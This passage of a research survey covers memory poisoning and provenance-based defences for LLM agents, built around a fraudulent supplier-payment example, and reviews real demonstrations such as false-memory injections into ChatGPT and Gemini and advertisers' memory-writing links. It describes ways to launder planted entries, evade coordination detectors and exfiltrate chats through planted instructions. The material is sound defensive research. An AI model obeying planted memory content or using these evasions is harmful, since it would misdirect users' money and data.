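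Both methods infer coordination from the text of the passages. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, instead uses how the entries got into the memory, checking whether a batch of retrieved entries has the same writer, arrived in a burst, or came from the same context. It flags clear cases without calling a language model and sends borderline ones to a model to judge. Deshmukh and Das set the judge's threshold using honest batches, which limits the average false-alarm rate to about 8.2% as long as future honest batches resemble those.

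Across 12 attacks and 48 combinations of model, retrieval method and data, the typical share of attacks detected rose from 30% to 100%, with 68% fewer calls to the judge. Where the judge was weak, most detections came from the metadata check. When judging entries one by one, Mistral-7B detected none of the attacks and Llama-3.1-70B detected 31%, but the metadata check detected at least 93% in both cases.

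Three notes about the supplier's account from one mailbox within a few days would probably trigger the check. So would three genuine emails about a change of bank, but the office could resolve that false alarm with a phone call. Unlike CoordGuard, MemShield would not confuse three notes from one mailbox with matching notes from an invoice, a payment log and a phone call. The adversary could respond by using several accounts and spreading the notes over months, which takes more effort than rewording them.

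### Adaptive adversaries and private facts

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard with existing attacks that were not designed to defeat it. The CoordGuard team tried several adversaries that made their passages look less coordinated. The most successful raised the attack success rate to 29%, and one that took CoordGuard's score into account raised it from 18% to 22%. When the adversary planted five passages instead of three, enough to fill every place, the rate reached 38%. The team did not test an adversary that optimised its passages against the entire defended system.

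Jiao and colleagues came closer to that by letting an attacker generate 15 candidate passages and use feedback from GuardRAG to choose the best five. The attack succeeded 23% of the time with GuardRAG and 77% of the time without it. GuardRAG removed only 72% of the planted passages, compared with 95% to 100% in the standard test.

These experiments also used public questions, whose answers a model may have learned in training. That may be why GPT-4o resisted three planted passages much better than the older Llama-2-13B. The attacks succeeded 22% to 32% of the time on GPT-4o and 68% to 74% of the time on Llama-2-13B. The CoordGuard results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a larger model might do better on the same questions. It would lose that advantage on private facts such as the supplier's account number. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, which used facts specific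 to the agent's tasks, GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate of the ten models when no defence was used, at 67%.

Agent memories also change in ways that a fixed collection of documents does not. CoordGuard and GuardRAG need the planted passages to remain separate so that they can find a group. An agent that regularly tidies its memory might merge P1, P2 and P3 into one entry recording that the supplier has moved to the account ending in 77, which would leave no suspicious group to find. If the agent had merged H1 and H2 as well, the memory would hold one entry for each account, and neither voting nor a search for clusters could choose between them.

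## Proof and tests: deciding by where a claim came from

An agent can merge its entries without losing the record of where their text came from. If the memory software keeps that record itself, the office can decide in advance what the agent may do with a note from each source. For example, it can rule that email alone never authorises a payment. This can prevent P1 from triggering a payment, even though the record doesn't show whether P1 is true.

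### Biba's integrity rule

Most work on military computer security in the 1970s aimed to stop secrets from leaking. K. J. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, examined how to keep bad data out. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs can safely read it, but very few should be able to change it, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency.

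Biba gave every program and file an integrity level. His best-known policy, strict integrity, lets a program read only files at its own level or above and write only to files at its own level or below. Every step that information takes therefore satisfies

level of the file written ≤ level of the program ≤ level of the file read

Chaining these inequalities shows that information can never reach a file with a higher level than the file it started in, whatever its route or content.

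Suppose the mailbox has a low integrity level and the office's list of payees has a high one. Strict integrity protects the list completely but leaves little the agent can do, because it may not read email while it runs at the high level or change the list while it runs at the low level.

Biba also considered a more permissive policy, the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its level then drops to the lowest level it has read. The agent could read P1, but afterwards it couldn't pay anyone, including suppliers that P1 doesn't mention, until someone restarted it. Biba conceded that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. In another version, a program that has read low-level data can still write to a high-level file, but doing so lowers the file's level. Biba pointed out that this only makes improper changes apparent and doesn't prevent them. Careless programs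 could eventually reduce every file to the lowest level. An agent that merges its notes faces the same risk, since one email merged into a summary of fifty suppliers would lower the label of the whole summary.

All of these policies rely on someone having assigned the levels correctly, as the MITRE report acknowledges for strict integrity.

### Raising trust safely

Biba's strict rule blocks genuine changes of bank account as well as fraudulent ones, because the supplier's announcement arrives in a low-integrity mailbox and the new account number must reach a high-integrity payment. A practical system therefore needs endorsement, an operation that treats data as more trustworthy than the sources that influenced them. Allowing any endorsement breaks the simple guarantee that low-integrity information never influences high-integrity data.

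*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) shows that a system can still guarantee nonmalleable information flow, a property that combines two conditions. Robust declassification prevents an attacker from influencing which secrets a program releases. Transparent endorsement lets a program endorse data only in a trusted context, and only if whoever supplied the data could have read them.

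An auction shows why it matters whether a supplier can read what it supplies. Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but a badly designed system might let him submit "Alice's bid plus one" and compute the amount without showing it to him. If the auctioneer endorses that bid, Bob always wins at the lowest possible price. Transparent endorsement forbids endorsing it because it contains information Bob could not read.

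The office could make a similar mistake if it accepts new bank details from anyone who can state the amount of the last payment, but lets the agent fill in that amount from its own memory. The thief would then pass the test without knowing the answer.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, restated the property by comparing two attackers. Both can change untrusted data, but only one can make the changes depend on other data in the system, including secrets. A program is secure if this extra power doesn't help the attacker. They also proved, for a small programming language with suitable rules, that an attacker with full access to untrusted data can do no more than one who interacts only with the program's exceptions, such as endorsements. They verified their results with the proof checker Rocq.

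The exceptions are therefore the places for a designer to audit. An agent that pays suppliers might need only two exceptions: a confirmed phone call and a match with the bank's records. But the theorem covers programs in that language, and a language model isn't one, so the designer can apply the idea only to the ordinary software around the model.

### TMA-NM and the supplier payment

Louck built such software for agent memory and called it TMA-NM, for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". A monitor outside the language model oversees every write, retrieval and action. It has four parts:

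1. When an entry arrives, the monitor labels it by its channel. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, the agent's own notes may only inform, and outside content has no authority to act.
2. A derived note inherits the least trusted label among its sources. A tool's output does the same if the agent passed untrusted data into the tool.
3. If an untrusted entry is behind a serious action, such as a payment, the action needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or fresh approval from the user.
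4. The monitor logs its decisions in a chain of records, so that any later edit to the log is detectable.

Louck presents TMA-NM as an instance of nonmalleable information flow, but his version of transparent endorsement is looser than the 2017 definition. He requires that a trusted party raise the label but omits the condition on what the supplier of the data could read. TMA-NM's guarantees therefore depend on Louck's own model rather than on the earlier proofs.

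When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor checks whether any retrieved untrusted entries support the account number in the request. If none do, the payment goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor looks for two independent trusted sources, then for the user's approval.

| Proposed account | What supports it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | P1, P2 and P3 | Ask a colleague |
| 77 | A summary the agent wrote from P1 to P3 | Ask a colleague |
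| 77 | The three notes, the supplier register and the bank | Pay |
| 77 | The three notes and a colleague's approval | Pay once |
| 41 | The payment log | Pay |
| 41 | The payment log and an emailed invoice | Ask a colleague |

When an agent judges a claim by where it came from, the number of planted notes and how well they fit together make no difference, so three hundred coherent emails would get the same check as one.

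The last row follows from reading Louck's algorithm literally. An invoice that arrived by email is untrusted, so H1 triggers the search for two trusted sources, but the payment log is only one. An email that repeats the correct number would therefore make a correct payment harder. Louck also writes that values from a trusted tool need no prompt, so an implementation might or might not prompt in this case. Under the stricter reading, an adversary could delay payments but not redirect them.

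A colleague's approval covers only one action. The monitor ties it to the tool, the account number, the amount, the time and a single-use code, so changing the account number afterwards voids the approval.

The rule about inherited labels also covers the payment log's record of any invoice already paid to 77. The number came from the mailbox, so the record inherits the mailbox's label and can't be used to support the next payment. After discovering the fraud, the office could also use these labels to help find what to withdraw, as in truth maintenance.

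### Three theorems and one assumption

Laundering makes an entry of untrusted origin look as if it came from a trusted source. Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise an entry's authority. If D(x) is the label that the defence gives entry x, and τ is any sequence of the laundering steps he considers, a non-malleable defence satisfies

D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every entry x and every τ

He described a small agent memory in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and steps, and a program checked every state the memory could reach. The security condition was that no untrusted entry causes a serious action without two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that action. The three theorems are:

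- If the gate decides by an entry's content, or by a derivation link that laundering can change, some reachable state violates the condition.
- If the monitor doesn't bind labels to origins at the moment of writing, some reachable state violates it.
- If authority depends on the bound origin, and only two independent trusted sources or the user can raise it, none of the 3,270 reachable states violates it.

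The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck states the first theorem for any gate of the kind described, but a model checker can test only the rules it is given. For gates that read only content, the general result rests on the exchange argument about two offices with the same notes. The second theorem shows that this design fails without labels attached at the time of writing, but it does not show that every design would. Still, other researchers have reached the same view. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that a survey of memory security concluded that defences "cannot be retrofitted at retrieval or execution time alone".

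To go beyond three slots, Louck used an inductive argument. He wrote an invariant, a condition that includes the security condition, and started the checker from every state of the small model that satisfies it, even states the memory could never reach. No single step broke the invariant, for reasons that don't depend on the size of the memory:

- Writing only fills empty slots.
- Rewriting changes text and links, which the gate ignores.
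- Raising an entry's authority requires two independent trusted sources.
- The gate allows an action only if the security condition holds for it.

The checker verified these steps for the small model, and Louck argued by hand that they hold for any number of slots and sessions. The proof also shows that none of the other steps can bypass the gate, so the theorem is not trivial even though the gate in the last step enforces the same condition that the theorem guarantees.

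The theorems apply only if the monitor labels every channel correctly, an assumption that Louck states openly. Under that assumption, a successful attacker must have compromised either two independent trusted sources or the channel through which users give approval. A thief who takes over the mailbox gains nothing, because the mailbox was never trusted, but taking over the supplier register gives the thief one trusted source.

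Cryptographic signatures don't remove this assumption. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that an authorised component wrote an entry. If an attacker takes over such a component, the false entries it writes carry valid signatures and can look normal.

### Tracking derivation instead of origin

TMA-NM taints everything that an untrusted source touches, even if the source hardly influenced the result. A lineage defence tries to be more selective by estimating which earlier entries influenced each new one.

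Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, sign every entry and store links from it to the entries the model had in view when writing it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the older entry influenced the new one. A link is strong if its weight exceeds a threshold τ, and the new entry takes the worst label among its strongly linked parents:

risk(c) = max of risk(p) over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

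Here a higher number means less trust. Ouyang and Hou proved that if a chain of strong links connects an untrusted source to an entry, the entry is untrusted, however long the chain. The proof relies on each link passing on the untrusted label, so one weak link is enough to lose it. Suppose the first link weighs 0.9 and each later one weighs 70% of the one before. The fifth link then weighs about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would exclude it. Ouyang and Hou found that tracing the label across five steps with these weights required a threshold of 0.1 or less.

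MemLineage treats an entry with no strong links as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker who could push every weight below the threshold would defeat the defence at that point. A designer can instead treat such entries as untrusted, which causes more false alarms, or give every retrieved parent a weight of 1. The second option makes MemLineage much more like TMA-NM and equally unselective.

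Besides refusing a payment, MemLineage's gate can ask the user, retry without the untrusted notes, or replace a number from an unauthorised source with one from an authorised source. If the agent proposes paying account 77 and a trusted bill lists account 41, the gate can send the payment to 41 instead. This helps if account 77 is fraudulent, but if the supplier really has changed accounts, the money goes to the old one.

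In Ouyang and Hou's main tests, which used a scripted agent instead of a live language model, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack. They also ran a live model on six banking tasks. When they deliberately set it up to be vulnerable, the model failed all six tasks without a defence and none with MemLineage. With the ordinary setup, it failed only one of the six without a defence.

A third design, from Xu, Xiao and colleagues' *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), applies strict labels to each claim within a note separately. A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted supporting source, unless the system has recorded a user's confirmation for the same target and purpose. A summary of fifty suppliers could then keep its trusted claims about forty-nine of them even if the claim about the fiftieth were untrusted. Their policy on payments is stricter than Louck's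 because it always requires a user's confirmation, even when trusted tools agree.

They also measured how often ordinary summarising loses the source. They told models to write helpful memories but not to track how much to trust each source. In scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a public test of agent security, the models presented outside content as the user's own history, or as an established procedure, in 96% to 100% of cases. With correct labels and records of confirmation, their gate blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests. As with TMA-NM, a forged or wrong label from the platform breaks the guarantee.

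### The benchmark

Louck compared five defences on eight language models from six companies. The scenarios covered 12 fields, including payroll, procurement and healthcare, and involved actions such as making payments, changing settings and sending data. All figures are percentages of trials.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
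|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage tracking | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Tracking within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack but did no better than an undefended agent against laundering. Louck's scorer accepted any value that appeared in two entries, so P1 and P2 would have been enough to fool it. He therefore also tested a language model that rated each entry for malice, trying many cut-offs. Laundered entries looked as harmless as honest ones, so a cut-off that allowed every legitimate action let through 26% of laundering attacks, and the only cut-off that stopped them all also blocked every legitimate action.

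The lineage result is harder to interpret because Louck built his own version of the method, which trusted any entry whose links were inconclusive. Distrusting those entries instead, on three models, cut one type of laundering from 78% to zero but left another at 74%. It also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear. Louck did not test MemLineage with a weight of 1 for everything the model had read.

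No attack succeeded against TMA-NM in 192 trials of each type, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2%. The gate applies a fixed rule, so the model affects only how often an agent attempts the wrong action. When the origin labels were switched off, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the confirmation route, attacks still failed, but the agent completed 77% of ordinary tasks, down from 96%. Removing the log changed neither the attack success rate nor the task completion rate.

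Louck also connected the TMA-NM monitor to Mem0, a memory system that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without the monitor and in none with it, and both versions of the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. Mem0 could merge and reword entries freely because the monitor kept the labels in its own record.

The 100% for legitimate actions applies to actions that two trusted sources had already confirmed. In the last column, TMA-NM sends every unconfirmed action to a person. Two independent systems are unlikely to have a record of a supplier's new bank on the day the supplier announces it, so the office should expect to check each change by phone, as fraud advice recommends anyway. Louck did not measure how often two trusted sources are available for more routine actions.

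### When trusted sources fail together

Requiring two sources helps only if one compromise can't corrupt both. Louck counts two sources as independent if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and don't draw on the same upstream data. The supplier register and the bank would qualify, unlike two services from one vendor.

He tested this rule on three models by letting an attacker make trusted sources confirm the wrong value. A naive monitor counted sources by name, while TMA-NM's monitor also compared their domains.

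| Compromised sources | Confirmations required | Attack success, naive count | Attack success, domains compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two in separate domains | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two sharing a domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two in separate domains | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Comparing domains determined the outcome when the two sources shared a domain, but otherwise had no effect. Louck recommends three or more confirmations for large or irreversible payments, and the user's approval for the most serious actions. Each extra confirmation makes the attack harder but also sends more legitimate payments to a person for review.

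The monitor can compare only the domains that someone has recorded. If the supplier register imports its account numbers from the same emails the agent reads, and nobody has recorded this, the monitor will count the register as an independent source. Douceur's result on forged identities makes an exception for systems in which a central authority certifies identities. TMA-NM's monitor plays that role, so the office has to keep its list of sources and their connections accurate.

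### Protected actions, unprotected answers

TMA-NM guards payments and similar actions, but it doesn't stop the agent from answering a question with "77". The agent can show that the number came from an email, but the colleague who asked may not notice. Louck found that biased answers remained common under every defence he tested, including his own.

In an office, a biased answer can lead to a payment. Suppose a colleague asks the agent for the supplier's account, is told "77" and types an instruction to pay it. The number then arrives through the user's channel, which the monitor trusts. The same happens if the colleague approves the payment because the agent's answer sounded right. Xu and colleagues place tricks that obtain a real user's confirmation outside their main threat model, and Louck assumes that the attacker doesn't control the user's channel. Neither assumption covers a colleague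 who makes an honest mistake. The approval screen should therefore show where the account number came from, and the colleague should check it by calling the supplier on a phone number the office already had.

It can also be hard to tell which entry a number came from. The payment request contains the exact account number, but the model may have pieced it together from several entries. Louck's monitor catches this if the pieces pass through a tool it tracks, but not if the model combines them in its own reasoning. He left a complete solution to future work.

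### The cost of distrusting a source

A memory could protect answers as well as actions by using origin labels earlier, to rank untrusted entries lower when the agent retrieves them. Karunanidhi tested this with 120 questions from LongMemEval, a public test of memory for chat assistants, and planted the 360 plainly worded falsehoods that had all passed his content screen. The strongest version of that screen caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but these falsehoods contained no instructions.

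| Planted entries | Weight on the source | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved entries | Questions where a planted entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2% of the memory | None | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 1.2% of the memory | Weak | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| 1.2% of the memory | Strong | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

The weak weighting was the default in Karunanidhi's own released software, and its effect was indistinguishable from chance. A short calculation shows why. Leaving aside terms that are the same for both entries, the software scores each entry as

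score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where similarity measures how closely the entry matches the question, and trust is 0.7 for internal entries and 0 for untrusted ones. An internal entry h outranks an untrusted entry p if

wₛ × sim(h) + wₜ × 0.7 > wₛ × sim(p)

Rearranging gives the largest advantage in similarity that the weighting can overcome:

sim(p) − sim(h) < 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

The planted entries used the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. The default weights, wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60, gave a margin of 0.175, too small to overcome that advantage. The strong setting, wₜ = 0.35 and wₛ = 0.45, raised the margin to 0.544, which exceeded it.

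It was also enough to push honest entries far down the ranking. Suppose the office labels its payment log and delivery records internal and gives every email the lowest trust. The similarity scores in this example are invented, but they keep the measured advantage of 0.32.

| Entry | Similarity to "What is the supplier's account?" | Score, weak weighting | Score, strong weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
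| Payment log: paid into 41 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| Email: the account is now 77 | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Delivery record: arrives on Tuesdays | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

The strong weighting ranks the payment log above the email, as the office wants, but it also ranks the delivery record above the email, although that record doesn't mention an account. If the agent retrieves 15 entries and the memory holds 15 such internal records, the agent will never see the email, even if the supplier really has changed banks.

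Karunanidhi measured this drawback in a separate memory with no planted entries, where he labelled the true evidence untrusted. The agent answered 85.8% of questions correctly without source weighting, but only 4.2% with the strong weighting, because it retrieved no evidence for any question. In 96% of its answers it said it didn't know, which is safer than giving a thief's account number but doesn't help a user pay an invoice.

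Few offices would have all their evidence in untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an agent with a tenth of its evidence untrusted would lose about a tenth of its answers. The weighting looked much better in another test, where he marked the planted entries as untrusted along with about a fifth of the memory, choosing only harmless entries that no question needed. The strong weighting raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%, but he notes that part of that gain came from removing irrelevant entries, which a real office could not count on.

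The strong weighting also removed all the true evidence that came from untrusted channels, while planted entries still made up 8.8% of what the agent retrieved in the main test. The planted entries, unlike the true ones, had been worded to match the questions.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work for a score of this form in the conditions he measured. He tested only two weights, so his conclusion rests on the formula. Any weight that overcomes an advantage of 0.32 also ranks an honest untrusted entry below every internal entry within 0.32 of it in similarity. Whether enough internal entries fall in that range depends on the memory, but an office with years of records about one supplier would probably have enough.

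### A quota for untrusted entries

Karunanidhi proposes a quota instead. The memory would limit how many retrieved entries can be untrusted, but it would also reserve some places for untrusted entries so that they never disappear completely. He has not built or tested it.

The size of the quota would matter a great deal. In his main test, the agent retrieved 15 entries, three of them planted. A limit of three would have let all the planted entries in. A limit of one would have kept out at least two, but the remaining place would go to whichever untrusted entry best matched the question. In the undefended test, a planted entry ranked first for every question, so an honest email would probably lose that place to P1.

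A quota also needs correct labels, since a laundered entry would count as trusted and escape the limit. Karunanidhi therefore considers a quota and labels bound to entries when they are written to be a defence only when used together.

If an action gate like TMA-NM's came after the quota, the reserved place would not have to go to the right email. If the supplier has moved and its announcement takes the place, the agent can report the new number and ask a colleague to confirm it. If P1 takes the place instead, the agent asks about the thief's account, and the colleague's call to the supplier exposes the fraud before any money leaves.

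## Reports from deployed systems: what has been seen in use

Researchers staged the memory attacks in all the tests so far, mostly against agents they had set up themselves. Companies are also trying to poison memories in deployed products, mainly for advertising. But as of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe a planted cluster like P1 to P3 in anyone's private agent memory.

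### Companies that advertise to an assistant's memory

The largest set of real attempts comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests to remember a company favourably, for example as a trusted source on finance. The requests came from 31 companies in 14 industries, all real businesses promoting themselves. Free tools for making such links are easy to find, and their makers advertise them as a way to get into an assistant's memory.

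Microsoft counted attempts, but its report doesn't give how many people clicked the links or how many assistants stored the requests. It says only that the results varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft has since added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, including filters for known attack patterns and settings that let users see and delete stored memories. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

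Most of the requests were for a single entry. The most aggressive ones contained a whole sales pitch, with several mutually consistent claims about a product. These are the closest cases to a planted cluster, although in each, all the claims arrived in one message from one company. The 50 requests came from 31 companies, so some companies must have used more than one, and a user who followed several links might have ended up with several entries that agreed. Microsoft does not say whether this happened.

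A consistency check would probably have accepted most of these entries. "This site is a trusted source on finance" contradicts nothing in a memory with no entry on the site's reliability. Origin labels could fail too, because clicking the link submitted the request as if the user had typed it. A monitor like Louck's, which treats the user's channel as trusted, would then treat the advertiser's text as trusted too. To prevent this, the designer would have to give text that arrives through a link a separate, untrusted label.

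A memory entry that marks a source as reliable can also do more damage than one false fact, because the agent then gives more weight to whatever that source publishes later. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust comments that strangers leave there. For the office, the equivalent would be a planted note that the supplier's mailbox is reliable.

### Demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini

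In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to store false memories that its user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the earth was flat. According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory*, ChatGPT used these details in later sessions. Rehberger also planted an instruction to send the user's conversations to an outside website. OpenAI blocked the route through which the conversations leaked, but TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* called this a partial fix because outside content could still write to the memory. The false details about the user did not support one another.

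Rehberger reported a similar weakness in Google's Gemini in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. Techzine describes one hidden request to save information of the attacker's choosing, so this attack also didn't use a set of claims that support one another. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, explaining in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* that the attack relied on tricking the user and was not "scalable". Rehberger disagreed about the impact, arguing in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that false memories could still do significant harm to an individual user. Google was assessing only one way of planting memories, and a year later Microsoft found companies using another that needed only a click.

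Rehberger also pointed out that Gemini notifies users when it stores a new memory, so they can delete anything they don't recognise. This works well for a claim that the user is 102, but would work less well for "the supplier's account ends in 77", because the user may not know the right number.

Later disclosures follow the same pattern. In 2025 the security company Tenable described a way to plant commands in ChatGPT's memory that could leak its contents. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT* lists the weakness as unpatched. It was one of several that Tenable found in ChatGPT that year, and the company's *HackedGPT* reports that they were still present with GPT-5. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) covers a demonstration in which another group of researchers planted false memories that influenced agents' later answers and actions.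 All of these were findings by researchers, not attacks on real victims. As recently as November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) presented memory poisoning as a danger that researchers were warning about.

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint used an invented case to warn about false memories in AI agents. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the case, in which an assistant reads hidden text on a web page, stores a fake company as the official travel provider, and recommends it a month later when the user's flight is cancelled. The case involves only one false entry, but Forcepoint's proposed defence includes a consistency check. If a new memory conflicts with an existing entry about the official provider, the system holds the new memory and asks the user.

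This is a sensible use of a contradiction, because the check works without establishing which side is right. If H1 were in memory, the check would hold P1 and refer it to a colleague. It would find no conflict without H1, but Forcepoint would also record where each memory came from, treat a previously unseen vendor as a risk, and give extra weight to anything about bank details. TechRadar reports no tests of the proposal.

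Assistants are also starting to draw on more sources. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory can use uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. An email like P1 could then influence an answer without anyone asking the assistant to remember it, and a user who checks only the list of saved memories might not see it.

### Many websites with the same story

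The nearest public parallel to a planted cluster is on the open web, where many sites can repeat one claim and AI systems retrieve several of them at once. The best-studied example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, all copied from sources such as Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites look independent, but Viginum, a French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, traced the administration of the whole network to one company in Crimea.

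A check that counted websites could therefore count one publisher as 150 sources. Few people read the sites. One English-language site had about 955 visitors a month, which is partly why NewsGuard thinks the sites' real audience is AI systems.

Two audits in spring 2025 tested whether this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published its results in March. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) collected their answers on 22 April and published *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in October.

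| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts |
| Repetitions | Each prompt once per chatbot | Four runs per chatbot in each of two cities |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found links to the network at fairly similar rates, but their rates of false answers differ by a factor of about seven. The gap therefore probably comes more from how the two teams asked their questions and scored the answers than from the chatbots' exposure to Pravda articles.

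NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt that tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes by getting around its safeguards. Two thirds of the answers therefore came from prompts that pushed towards the false claim. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda domains in the replies.

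Even when asked neutrally whether Ukrainian soldiers of the Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots said yes. The story came from a staged video. In an informal test that the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checkers. By then reporters had written about the claims, partly because of NewsGuard's audit, so the later test may have been easier.

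NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts.

Neither figure measures the network's influence directly. NewsGuard's 34% comes to 151 answers, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to the network, so at least 95 repeated a false claim without such a link. Some of those chatbots don't show their sources, and others may have taken the claim from the outlets that the network copies. In the later study, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The averages also combine products that behaved differently. Copilot gave almost all of the 34 answers with links but only 104 of the answers overall, while Gemini gave most of the answers that supported false claims.

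### Topics that nobody else has covered

Alyukov and colleagues examined whether the network had "groomed" chatbots, meaning that it had flooded the web with enough falsehoods to change their answers. They reasoned that if it had, chatbots would link to it in response to all kinds of questions, but how often the links appeared depended heavily on the topic.

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers with a link to the network |
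|---|---|---|
| Three well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five prompts adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Five very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The specific claims included stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, with details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main problem is data voids, topics with so little reliable coverage that a search returns mostly poor sources. A false answer appears only when a user asks a very specific question about such a topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

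A data void is the public equivalent of a memory with no legitimate entries on a question. But on the three well-covered topics, 3.6 million articles a year produced no links. Three topics are too few to show that volume never matters, but the pattern fits the patient-record experiments, where an attack worked best against an empty memory.

An adversary can look for a data void and fill it, so grooming and data voids are less opposed than the study's title suggests. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but doubt that the Pravda network does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids, and an article in Lawfare describes both deliberate attempts to fill voids and stories that fill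 them as they spread. A thief who wants to redirect an office's payments can also target a void, by picking a supplier the office has only just approved.

The remedies for data voids carry over fairly well to an agent's memory. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that news organisations fill data voids in advance and that search engines warn users when a query hits one. Similarly, an office can store each supplier's confirmed bank details when it approves the supplier, before any email about them arrives. Its agent can also warn a colleague when everything it knows about an account comes from one mailbox. However, nobody outside the office can see what its agent remembers, so journalists can't find and correct a false memory as they can a false story on the public web.

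The study was small and was presented as preliminary. The chatbots in both audits date from early 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them, so neither 34% nor 5% is a good estimate for an assistant in use today. Both audits also concerned public events, not private facts such as the supplier's account number.

### What incident reports leave out

Counting entries in an incident database gives a distorted picture. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to write its summaries. Its *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50, but Microsoft had found about 50 requests from 31 companies. The headline of the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) suggests a criminal attack, but the entry describes Rehberger's demonstration.

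Missing cases are a bigger problem than inflated ones. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which finds advertisers who give the assistant an explicit instruction. P1 to P3 contain no such words, so the search would miss them. Microsoft also warns that users may not realise someone has tampered with an assistant's memory, or know how to check. If the office paid the thief, it would probably report an ordinary email fraud and might never mention the agent's memory. The lack of public reports about planted clusters is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses them.

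Field reports show that companies use links and web pages to try to write to the memory of other people's assistants, and that several major products have had weaknesses that made this possible. The reports can't show how often an attempt succeeds unnoticed. They also can't show whether a given consistency check would have stopped one, because that depends on what else the memory held at the time. Microsoft published the text of several requests, but not the contents of any memory that received them. Testing a check against a real case would require the planted entry, the entries already stored, their origin labels and a record of which ones the agent retrieved before it acted.
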